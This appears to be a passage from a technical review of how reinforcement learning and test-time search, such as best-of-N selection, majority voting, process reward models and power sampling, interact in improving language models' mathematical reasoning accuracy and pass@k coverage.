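*Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone et al., 2025) applies reinforcement learning (GRPO) to the training problems most relevant to a given test, chosen from a collection of about 265,000. This test-time curriculum raised Qwen3-8B's single-answer accuracy on AIME 2025 from 23.3% to 41.7% and its coverage with eight answers from 40% to 62%. Search therefore added 16.7 points before training and about 20 afterward. The interaction is close to +4 points, or about one AIME problem, so the gains were roughly additive. On average across seven benchmarks in mathematics,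 programming and science, training also raised coverage at larger N and improved majority voting.

Part of such a gain could come from learning to present answers properly. Hübotter and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens and counted any response without a recognisable final answer as wrong. To allow for this, they divided the untrained model's accuracy by its share of well-formed responses. The result is an upper limit on how often its reasoning was right, provided that badly formed responses are no more likely to contain correct reasoning than well-formed ones. For example, if 30% of responses are correct and 75% are well formed, the limit is 40%, so an accuracy of 55% after training would include at least 15 points of better reasoning. By this measure, reasoning improved substantially in their experiments.

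The increase may still not represent new ability. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, and in several fields the result came close to the same model with thinking mode on. Training may have given the non-thinking mode access to skills that the thinking mode already had. Their summary figures also use the best checkpoint from each training run, chosen by its score on the test problems, which somewhat favors the trained model.

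Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) suggest that earlier fine-tuning determines whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers coverage. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) to versions saved along the way. On GSM8K, after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised single-answer accuracy from about 2% to 18% and raised coverage with 32 answers. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, fine-tuning raised coverage and reinforcement learning then slightly lowered it. They suggest that after fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly refines what the model has already learned.

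This explanation does not easily fit the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematical models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still lost coverage at large N. One possible reason is that the Qwen models' pretraining data already contained many worked solutions. Another is that 32 answers are too few to reveal a crossing, since many of the crossings in the earlier work appeared only with more answers. Bansal and colleagues also gave the pretrained model eight worked examples in its prompt and the trained one none. Some of their runs from the earliest versions failed to improve. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning was less effective until they added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data. Quadrupling the model's size did not have the same effect.

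### Problems gained and problems lost

Newer work looks at individual problems, because total coverage can stay similar when gains and losses cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. A model may therefore have learned to solve new problems even if its total coverage falls.

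Some of these gains would have appeared without training. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% chance of no success in 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of at least one if the same model tries another 256 times. Testing the untrained model twice would show how many problems go from unsolved to solved by chance. A second experiment in the same work is more convincing because its test problems were not selected for past failures. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its total coverage with 256 answers on difficult benchmarks.

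*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to "boundary" problems, which the untrained model rarely solves. Easy problems are safe because correct solutions are common, and problems the model never solves have almost no coverage to lose. On a boundary problem, training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling any of the rare correct solutions. This is plausible because, at a success rate of 1%, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. GRPO therefore usually has nothing to reinforce on that problem, while updates from other problems keep changing the policy.

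The same lack of reward limits how much ordinary RLVR can gain on very hard problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this limit, allowing the model to solve problems it could not solve before training. The loss of coverage thus seems to depend on which problems developers train on and for how long, and some training objectives are designed to prevent it.

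### Sampling in place of training

If RLVR mainly concentrates probability on solutions to which the untrained model already assigns high probability, sampling differently from that model should produce much of the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the untrained model's probability for each complete solution to a power α and samples in proportion to the result. With α = 4, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. In terms of the earlier theory, power sampling tilts the policy using the solution's own log-probability as the reward, so it needs neither training nor a checker.

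Lowering the temperature also favors probable text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a model can write three two-token texts, AB with probability 0.44, and BA and BB with probability 0.28 each. Power sampling with an exponent of 2 squares the probabilities of the complete texts, which gives A a 55% chance of being the first token because it begins the single most probable text. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token alone, which gives A only a 38% chance because the two texts that begin with B are counted together. Power sampling thus avoids first tokens that are probable only because they lead to many mediocre continuations.

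Computing the new probabilities exactly would require every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate them with a standard method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of text, then rewrites everything from a random position in what it has written so far. The method keeps or rejects the new version at random, with odds that depend on the probability the model assigns to each version. After ten attempts, the model moves on to the next block.

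| Model, accuracy on MATH500 | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 85% of GRPO's improvement over ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature alone achieved between half and two thirds of that improvement, so it could have provided much of the gain that seems to come from training. On Phi, GRPO hardly improved accuracy, so power sampling's lead may reflect unsuccessful training more than good sampling.

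Power sampling also preserved coverage. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with power sampling had higher coverage than the GRPO-trained version for every N above 1, and at large N it matched the untrained model. This is further evidence that much of the single-answer gain from RLVR does not require new knowledge. However, power sampling uses 8.84 times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling, so the GRPO-trained model could generate almost nine answers with the same number of tokens. The main comparison shows that this kind of search can replace much of the training, but it does not include power sampling on the GRPO-trained model, so it does not show what the two would achieve together.

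### What a crossing means for someone who draws eight answers

If the base model overtakes the trained model only at 256 answers, that is little reason to avoid the trained model when drawing eight. In a small experiment with Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved accuracy by 2.1 points with one answer and coverage by about 4.8 points with 4 to 16 answers. With 64 answers, coverage was 66.7% before training and 63.3% after. Anyone drawing eight answers would therefore do better with the trained model, even with an exact checker. The paper calls the result decisive, but the coverage figures at 64 answers correspond to 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the crossing may depend on a single problem.

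Without an exact checker, the rare correct answers that give the untrained model its advantage are also hard to identify. If one of 256 sampled answers is correct, and a reward model has an independent 1% chance of ranking each wrong answer above it, the reward model would pick the correct answer only about 8% of the time. With one correct answer among eight, it would do so about 93% of the time, although both problems count as solved when measuring coverage.

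Majority voting makes even less use of rare successes. Suppose training lowers the success rate from 1% to zero on one problem and raises it from 30% to 80% on another. With 256 answers and an exact checker, training looks harmful, because coverage falls from 92% to zero on the first problem and was already almost 100% on the second. With a vote over eight answers, the loss on the first problem is negligible, since a single correct answer would rarely have won, and correct answers are now usually in the majority on the second. This can explain how Shao and colleagues found that training improved voting accuracy without increasing coverage.

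## How much selection adds across trained models

A coverage curve shows how much search could gain with a perfect selector. In practice, developers select answers with a vote or a reward model, and several studies measure how much this adds to trained models. Most compare a trained policy with and without search, but leave out the untrained half of the four-cell comparison. They can still show which policies gain most from selection, and training may change the properties that make the gain large.

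### Predicting the gain from a policy's answers

*Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (Zhang and Li, 2027) measures how much best-of-64 adds for 56 configurations, each a trained model paired with a type of task. The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each had gone through supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or one of four methods that learn from preference data. Forty configurations were tested on the first 200 problems of the GSM8K test set, with answers limited to 512 tokens, and 16 on 200 short programming tasks.

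Zhang and Li sampled 64 answers per problem at each of three temperatures. They selected answers with Skywork-Reward, a general 8-billion-parameter reward model that gives each whole answer one score. It is not a process reward model (PRM), so the results may not carry over to step-by-step scoring. They defined the gain as best-of-64 accuracy minus the average accuracy of the same 64 answers. This avoids a flaw in the older crossed experiments, which compared search over sampled answers with a single greedy answer.

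Single-answer accuracy (pass@1) predicted the gain from selection poorly. Zhang and Li fitted a regression to all configurations except those sharing one model checkpoint and task, then predicted the gains of the group they had left out. They repeated this for every group and compared the predicted order of the configurations with the measured one, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With pass@1 as the only input, the correlation was −0.24 ± 0.36. The negative sign means little, because leaving out a group with large gains lowers the average gain of the rest, so a regression with an uninformative input predicts too little for that group.

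The relation is weak partly because pass@1 does not measure how successes are spread over problems. Search adds nothing if a policy solves some problems every time and never solves the others.

Answer entropy captures some of this difference. For one problem it is −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is the share of the 64 answers that reach a given final answer and the sum is over distinct final answers. It is zero if all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. The average entropy over all problems predicted the order of the gains with a correlation of 0.889.

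The agreement rate, the share of pairs of answers that match, reached only 0.57. It gives rare answers less weight than entropy does. Suppose one policy splits its answers evenly between two values, while another gives one value 70% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 30 others. Both have an agreement rate of about 0.5, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.63 for the second. A reward model can pick a correct answer that appears only once or twice, so rare answers may affect its gain more than they affect the agreement rate.

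Zhang and Li's main predictor combines four statistics:

- the median entropy over problems
- how much the share of the most common answer varies from problem to problem
- how much answers to the same problem vary in length
- how early the first correct answer typically appears in the sample

It reached a correlation of 0.90 over all 56 configurations. On the 50 with complete data, it reached 0.890, almost the same as average entropy alone. Entropy is also easier to use because, unlike the position of the first correct answer, it needs no answer key.

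Raising the temperature makes answers more varied and single answers less accurate, which might explain part of these correlations. But an earlier version of the predictor, with 18 statistics, did about equally well within each temperature, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.87. When Zhang and Li fitted the four-statistic predictor to GSM8K and applied it to MATH500, the correlation was 0.79. It was 0.85 when they used a different reward model to choose the answers, and 0.78 to 0.94 when they left out one kind of training at a time. The correlation was lowest for GRPO, but that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only eight configurations.

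The 18-statistic version did not predict gains from majority voting (correlation 0.00). Entropy has a weakness here because it does not depend on which answers are correct. If 60% of a policy's answers are correct and 40% share one wrong value, a majority vote over 64 answers is correct about 95% of the time, a gain of 35 points. If the proportions are reversed, the entropy is the same but voting lowers accuracy by 35 points. Selection with a reward model can pick a minority answer, so its gain depends less on which answer is most common.

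The 18-statistic version also failed, with a correlation of −0.56, when Zhang and Li left out all the programming tasks and then tried to predict them. Their agreement statistics for programs compared only function names and argument lists, which can match even when two programs behave differently. The method therefore needs final answers that software can compare, which most mathematics benchmarks have.

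These results suggest that training could reduce the gain from search by concentrating a policy's answers on fewer values, which leaves the selector less to choose from. But the correlations are across different models as well as different kinds of training, and Zhang and Li did not test whether the gain falls when training lowers a given model's entropy.

### Do more accurate policies gain less?

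In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the same selectors to six policies on MATH500. The table shows the results for their own PRM, averaged over best-of-N with 8 to 128 answers. The last column gives the gain as a share of the problems that a single answer got wrong.

| Policy | One answer | Best-of-N | Gain in points | Failures removed |
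|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 43.6% | 61.2% | 17.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 63.3% | 11.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 78.3% | 12.5 | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 76.1% | 7.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 84.1% | 6.7 | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 83.3% | 4.1 | 20% |

The gain from selection in percentage points falls almost steadily as single-answer accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.94. The share of failures that selection removes varies much less and does not fall steadily. By this measure, selection helps the strongest of these policies only somewhat less than the weakest.

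Differences between the two studies could explain why this strong correlation seems to conflict with Zhang and Li's result. Gan and colleagues used one benchmark and policies whose accuracies range from 44% to 79%, so some policies had much more room to improve than others. Zhang and Li pooled results from mathematics and programming at three temperatures, so policies of similar accuracy could differ more in how varied their answers were.

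The two Llama models are the same size, and the newer one gains 10.5 points less from search. But no two rows show the same model before and after further training, so the table does not isolate the effect of that training. The distilled model's single-answer score is surprisingly low for a reasoning model. Limits on answer length or other test settings may have lowered it, in which case the model's gain from selection partly reflects those settings.

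### A reward model against a vote

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they try approaches, check them and start again. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary*, tested whether a PRM could improve two of these models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both trained with reinforcement learning. They scored every step with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and chose the solution whose lowest step score was highest. They also asked each reasoning model to score its own solutions. The table shows accuracy with 64 answers per problem on two AIME exams and on CNMO 2024, a Chinese competition.

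| Model and exam | One answer | Majority vote | PRM | Own scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| QwQ-32B, CNMO 2024 | 77.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
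| DeepSeek-R1, CNMO 2024 | 77.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

In Feng and colleagues' results, PRM selection raised accuracy on every exam by 5.5 to 13.4 points over a single answer. They conclude that existing PRMs fail to improve strong reasoning models, but this is true only in comparison with majority voting. Search therefore still helped after reinforcement learning, though majority voting was enough to get the same benefit.

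The exams have too few problems to rank the selectors precisely. The scores imply that each AIME exam has 30 problems and CNMO has 18, for a total of 78. With a single answer, QwQ-32B solved 56 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 57. Both models solved 64 with voting, 64 with the PRM and 66 with self-scoring, so self-scoring beat voting by only two problems for each model. QwQ-32B's 10-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems, and the standard error of its single-answer accuracy on that exam is 8.6 points.

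With fewer answers, the PRM was sometimes one problem behind the vote and sometimes one ahead. With eight answers on AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's coverage was 73.3%, but its majority vote was right on 76.7% of problems, which is impossible if both figures came from the same answers. Differences of one problem in these results are therefore weak evidence.

For QwQ-32B, coverage exceeded the vote by two problems on AIME 2024 and by five on AIME 2025. Such gaps are hard to close because right answers can be rare. On four of the AIME 2025 problems, only one to four of QwQ-32B's 64 answers were right. A vote almost never selects answers that rare, and a reward model has to score them above about 60 wrong ones.

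### Models that score their own answers

Self-scoring is attractive because reinforcement learning seems to make models better judges. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, Feng and colleagues measured average scores of 83.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 83.7 for QwQ-32B, compared with 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter PRM. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, its judgments and accuracy both improved, and the judgments often improved first. Training could therefore improve both the policy and the selector, in which case the gains from training and search would reinforce each other. Feng and colleagues did not report self-scored search on the model before training, which would be needed to test this.

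Liu and colleagues tested ten models on solving problems and judging solutions, and found a strong correlation between the two abilities. GPT-4o was an exception. It solved only about 12% of problems on two AIME exams but judged mathematics solutions correctly 75.3% of the time, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3, which solved about 54%.

A model also judges solutions less reliably when it cannot solve the problem itself. Counts that Feng and colleagues give for ProcessBench show that DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it could not. QwQ-32B judged 83% and 72% correctly. Selection matters most on problems that a model usually gets wrong, so average judging scores overstate how much self-scoring can help.

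Feng and colleagues examined some of the hardest problems individually. On one CNMO problem, three of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions were correct. It approved 55 solutions, two of them correct, for a precision of 3.6%. DeepSeek-R1 had 19 correct solutions to the same problem and approved 39, ten of them correct, for a precision of 25.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that stronger models evaluate themselves more reliably, but on this problem both models' precision was slightly below what random approval would give.

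Across all the hard problems listed in the paper combined, QwQ-32B approved 33% of its correct solutions and 22% of its wrong ones, while DeepSeek-R1 approved 35% and 21%. The two models were about equally good at telling right from wrong, and DeepSeek-R1's higher precision came almost entirely from having more correct solutions. Approval raised the odds that a solution was right by a factor of only about 1.5 for QwQ-32B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-R1.

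### Why PRMs struggle with long reasoning

Most early PRMs learned from short solutions by weaker models. Liu and colleagues describe how reward models lose accuracy when solution style or problem difficulty changes. In one experiment they cite, randomly replacing some words in the answers lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. But they also cite work in which PRMs trained on easy problems still helped on harder ones, improving weighted voting by 8% to 10% over a plain vote.

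Long reasoning poses another problem for PRMs, because a model may make a mistake and then correct it. The people who labeled PRM800K stopped at the first error, so a PRM trained on that dataset has had few examples of such corrections to learn from. Gan and colleagues trained a standard PRM on a fifth of PRM800K. Using it to select answers raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on MATH500 from 43.6% to 57.2%, but lowered that of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 51.6% to 46.0%.

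Scoring a solution by its lowest step makes this worse. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 1% of sound steps. A correct solution with 10 steps then has a 10% chance of containing such a score, and one with 200 steps has an 87% chance. A mistake that the solution later corrects has the same effect, since its low score remains the minimum.

Gan and colleagues designed their PRM to allow for recovery. For each step it estimates a "break" probability *a*, that sound reasoning becomes unsound, and a "repair" probability *b*, that the step fixes an earlier error. If *g* is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

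*g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)*b*

Suppose the reasoning starts out sound and a step has a break probability of 0.8, so *g* falls to 0.2. If the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, *g* rises to 0.75. Without repair it would fall to 0.19. The PRM learns from human step labels where they exist and otherwise from whether the final answer is right.

With this PRM, the distilled model reached 63.3%. Modeling repair explains only a small part of this result, since fixing the repair probability at zero lowered best-of-N accuracy by just 0.8 points on average over the six policies. Training on final answers alone gave nearly the same best-of-N accuracy as the full method. An existing 7-billion-parameter PRM with much more step-level training data reached 61.0% on the distilled model. Broader training data may therefore matter more than explicitly modeling repair.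 *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) is another PRM designed for long chains of thought.

A PRM can also lose measured accuracy by correctly rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model check correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of them. A PRM gains no measured accuracy by rejecting such solutions when the benchmark checks only the final answer, whereas a vote counts them in full. PRMs detect these flaws imperfectly. When Ye and colleagues discarded the half of the correct answers that a PRM rated lowest, they removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%.

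Generative verifiers write out a critique before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues collected comparisons between these and reward models that output only a score, both built on the same base model. On MATH500, the generative verifier reached about 87% and the scoring model about 80% when choosing among 32 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. On AIME 2024, with eight answers from a larger model, they reached about 33% and 30%, a difference of one problem. Writing critiques also takes more computation than producing a score.

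A verifier can be small. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to compare candidate solutions and choose one. The trained model consistently beat majority voting, including on candidates generated by the same model before that training. Combining scores with votes is an easier improvement. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) found reward-weighted voting noticeably more robust than taking the top-scored answer on recent competition problems. Feng and colleagues tested only the top-scored answer, so their comparison doesn't show whether weighting votes by the PRM's scores would have improved the results of voting.

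Benchmark scores are of limited help in choosing a reward model. Liu and colleagues compared six PRMs on ProcessBench and as selectors for two policies. PRMs with higher ProcessBench scores tended to do better in search, but one with a middling score came first in four of six search tests. The ranking also changed with the policy, so the best selector for a policy before training may not be the best afterwards.

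### More answers, more overrated ones

Drawing more answers also gives a reward model more chances to pick a wrong one that it overrates, as the theory of best-of-N predicts. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models this with two score distributions, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. For large N, the result depends on which distribution produces the highest scores.

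A simple case shows how training enters. Suppose a reward model ranks correct answers above nearly all wrong ones, but gives a small share *h* of the wrong answers a higher score than any correct one. With a success rate of *p*, one draw is an overrated wrong answer with probability *e* = (1 − *p*)*h*. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample contains a correct answer and no overrated one, so its accuracy is

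(1 − *e*)^N − (1 − *p* − *e*)^N

| Policy | One answer | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, *p* = 20%, *h* = 1% | 20% | 86% | 60% | 2% |
| Trained, *p* = 60%, *h* = 1% | 60% | 94% | 77% | 13% |
| Trained, *p* = 60%, *h* = 3% | 60% | 82% | 46% | 0.2% |

If training leaves *h* unchanged, the trained policy's advantage over the untrained one shrinks from 40 points with one answer to 8 with 16 answers, then grows to 18 with 64. The trained policy produces fewer wrong answers and therefore fewer overrated ones. But if training also shifts the remaining wrong answers towards those that the reward model overrates, as in the third row, the trained policy does worse with search than the untrained one. Math-Shepherd may be a mild case of this, since it falls behind majority voting after PPO. The same pair of policies can show quite different interactions depending on the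 N at which they are measured.

The risk that an accepted answer is wrong is greatest on hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) calculates this risk for a check that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of accepted answers are wrong when the policy succeeds half the time, and about half are wrong when it succeeds 1% of the time. Human experts confirmed the pattern on real solutions, finding more false passes on problems that needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

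Yu, Wu and Block (2026, *From Curiosity to Caution*) measured the effect of selecting from up to 512 answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When they selected with a general reward model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar-looking answers. They trained a small network on the Llama model's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, and the size of the error sets the penalty.

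With this correction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward score also did well, peaking at 81.3%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding unusual answers rather than from better use of the reward model. The correction also reduced the decline on MATH500, but accuracy there peaked at only about 12%, so the result is weaker evidence about competent policies.

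The correction has to match the policy. Yu and colleagues trained the network on answers from the policy they were testing, and training that policy further would change which answers are typical. The old network might then penalise solutions that this training introduced. Refitting the network would avoid this, but the selector would then differ between the cells of a four-cell comparison.

### What saturated benchmarks leave to measure

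Strong models now have little room to improve on the standard benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, lists MATH500 and AIME 2025 as legacy evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Liu and colleagues report that two leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had single-answer averages of about 92% on AIME 2024 and 88% to 89% on AIME 2025. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The best AI models scored 35 out of 42 a year earlier.

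Even small models have little room left to improve on GSM8K. In an experiment by Gan and colleagues, GRPO raised a policy's accuracy from 78.6% to 88.2% on MATH500 but only from 92.5% to 94.2% on GSM8K. A small gain from training or search on such a benchmark may reflect the choice of problems more than the method.

Changing the scale does not solve the problem. Suppose search raises a model's accuracy on MATH500 from 98% to 99%. That halves the error rate, which would be a large effect on a harder test, but it amounts to only five more correct answers. Without pairing the results by problem, the standard error of the gain is about 0.8 points, so the gain is barely distinguishable from noise. On AIME, a single lucky answer can halve the error rate by raising the score from 28 to 29 out of 30.

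Researchers can leave room for improvement by testing weaker models, as Zhang and Li did with small models and short answers on GSM8K, but the measured gains then come from policies far less accurate than current leading systems. Researchers can instead use harder problems, but many of these ask for a proof. Proofs have no final answer to vote on, so the selector has to judge the reasoning itself, the task at which both PRMs and self-scoring models are least reliable.

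## Training a model for the search it will be used with

The gains from training and search overlap partly because ordinary training does not account for search. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of a single answer, whereas best-of-N accuracy depends on the best of N answers, or on the one the selector ranks highest. The two aims can conflict, as when training raises single-answer accuracy but lowers coverage. Several groups have therefore changed the training objective to maximise accuracy with search.

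The same conflict arises in supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on MATH to give final answers without any working. After one pass through the training problems, the model solved 4.4% of test problems with one answer and 65.2% with 256. After four passes, it solved 7.4% with one answer but 44.5% with 256. It now assigned high probability to a single answer on many problems, and most of those answers were wrong, so extra samples tended to repeat the same mistake. Easy problems contributed to this. Late in the first pass, Chen and colleagues calculated how training on new problems of each difficulty would affect coverage with 256 answers, and found that the easiest would already lower it.

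### The gradient for coverage

Coverage rises with the single-answer success rate *p* at a rate of N(1 − *p*)^(N−1), so by the chain rule

∇coverage = N(1 − *p*)^(N−1) · ∇*p*

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows ∇*p*. Training for coverage follows it too, but multiplies it by a weight that differs between problems. The factor (1 − *p*)^(N−1) is the chance that the other N − 1 answers all fail, which is the only case in which one more right answer makes a difference. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives this reweighting, and *Compute Aligned Training* applies it to the scores that GRPO gives to each answer.

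With 16 answers, the weight is 13.8 on a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, 7.4 at 5% and 0.08 at 30%. The weight equals 1 at a solve rate of about 17%, and search amplifies small training gains only below that rate.

The hardest problems still don't dominate training, because ∇*p* shrinks as *p* approaches zero. A small increase δ in the log-odds of success raises *p* by about δ*p*(1 − *p*), and so raises coverage by about δN*p*(1 − *p*)^N, which is largest at *p* = 1/(N + 1). The same increase in log-odds therefore raises single-answer accuracy most on problems the policy solves half the time, and coverage with 16 answers most on problems it solves about 6% of the time.

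In practice *p* is unknown, so training has to estimate the weight from a group of sampled answers. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, do this by changing the rewards. With a group of *n* answers and a target of N, each right answer gets a reward of N/*n*, and each wrong answer gets N/*n* times the estimated coverage of N − 1 answers drawn from the rest of the group. They prove that the resulting gradient is correct on average.

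If the group has 16 answers, the target is 8 and only one answer is right, that answer gets a reward of 0.50 and each wrong one gets 0.23. If four are right, each still gets 0.50, but each wrong one gets 0.47, so training hardly favors right answers. *RSPO* (2025) uses a different estimator, which rewards only right answers and lowers their reward as they become more common.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a slightly different weight because it maximises the logarithm of a probability. Chen and colleagues replaced the usual loss, −log *p*, with −log(1 − (1 − *p*)^N), where *p* is now the probability of the reference answer. This multiplies the usual gradient by

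N*p*(1 − *p*)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − *p*)^N)

For 16 answers, the factor is 0.93 at a probability of 1%, 0.40 at 10% and below 0.001 at 50%. An example therefore has little further effect once its probability is well above 1/N, which limits the model's confidence.

### Gains with many answers, losses with one

The table shows the change in coverage on MATH, in percentage points, from training for a target N instead of using the ordinary objective. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on worked solutions, *Compute Aligned Training* fine-tuned Mistral-7B on final answers, and Walder and Karkhanis applied reinforcement learning to Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

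| Model and training | Target N | One answer | Target N | Another N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning | 64 | −2.1 | +3.4 | +1.9 with 16 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning | 16 | −1.3 | +4.6 | +6.4 with 64 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning | 64 | −2.3 | +7.8 | +3.1 with 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reinforcement learning | 8 | −1.6 | +5.5 | +5.8 with 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 8 | −2.5 | +3.6 | +5.1 with 16 |

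Every model scored higher at its target N and one to three points lower with a single answer. The gains extended to other values of N well above 1, so a developer who is unsure how many answers to draw needs only a rough target. Of the many targets Chen and colleagues tried, none was best at every N, and the best target for a given N was usually close to that N.

Some of these differences are less certain than others. Walder and Karkhanis averaged three training runs, with standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8 points. The Mistral accuracies have standard errors of about two points, so the 7.8-point gain is clear but the smaller ones are less so. Differences of half a point mean little in the Llama-3.1 figures. After ordinary training, measured coverage there rises by 0.7 points from one answer to two and by 1.9 from two to four, or 0.95 per added answer, although the gain per answer in true coverage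 can never increase as N grows.

These comparisons leave out the policy before training, so they don't show whether the gains from training and search add. They do show that training for search preserves more of the gain from search than ordinary training does. However, a larger gain from search is not a benefit in itself. With 64 answers, search added 54.1 points to the Mistral model trained for 64 and 44.0 to the ordinarily trained one, but 2.3 points of that 10.1-point difference arose because the model trained for 64 was less accurate with a single answer.

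Training for several answers need not reduce accuracy with one answer. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model for eight answers during the first 1,500 steps and then switched to the ordinary objective. The final model had higher coverage than ordinary training gave at every N above 1, with no loss at N = 1. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, training Gemma-2-9B for eight answers raised single-answer accuracy to 26.7%, while ordinary training stalled at 2.0%. When correct answers are very rare, a policy that keeps using more approaches finds more correct answers to learn from.

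The best target can also be smaller than the number of answers that search will use. Walder and Karkhanis drew 16 answers per problem in training. Gemma's coverage with 16 answers was 48.4% when they used a target of 8, compared with 44.8% under an earlier method whose target was all 16. They attribute the difference to noise in the gradient. A group of 16 answers contains 12,870 subsets of eight to average over, but only one subset of 16.

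*Compute Aligned Training* also tested reinforcement learning on MATH. Standard GRPO solved 8.27% of problems with one answer and 35.80% with 32, while training for 16 answers raised the figure at 32 to 40.00%. A version trained for four answers also improved single-answer accuracy. However, with 16 answers, all three models scored between 30.3% and 32.5%, a range of about one standard error, even though one of them had been trained for that number. The 4.2-point gain at 32 is only about two standard errors, assuming that pairing the results by problem reduces the error as much as it usually does. The models were also weak, as the standard one solved about half as many problems with one answer as the fine-tuned Mistral model had.

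All of these results assume an exact checker, which is available after training in formal theorem proving because a program called a proof assistant verifies every step. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to write formal proofs and limited its confidence in each step. If no step gets a probability much above 1/*B*, the model explores roughly *B* options at each point, and a proof with *k* steps has a probability of about *B*^(−*k*). With *B* = 8, a given four-step proof turns up about once in 4,096 attempts and a six-step proof about once in 262,000. A wider search therefore finds more unusual short proofs but fewer long ones.

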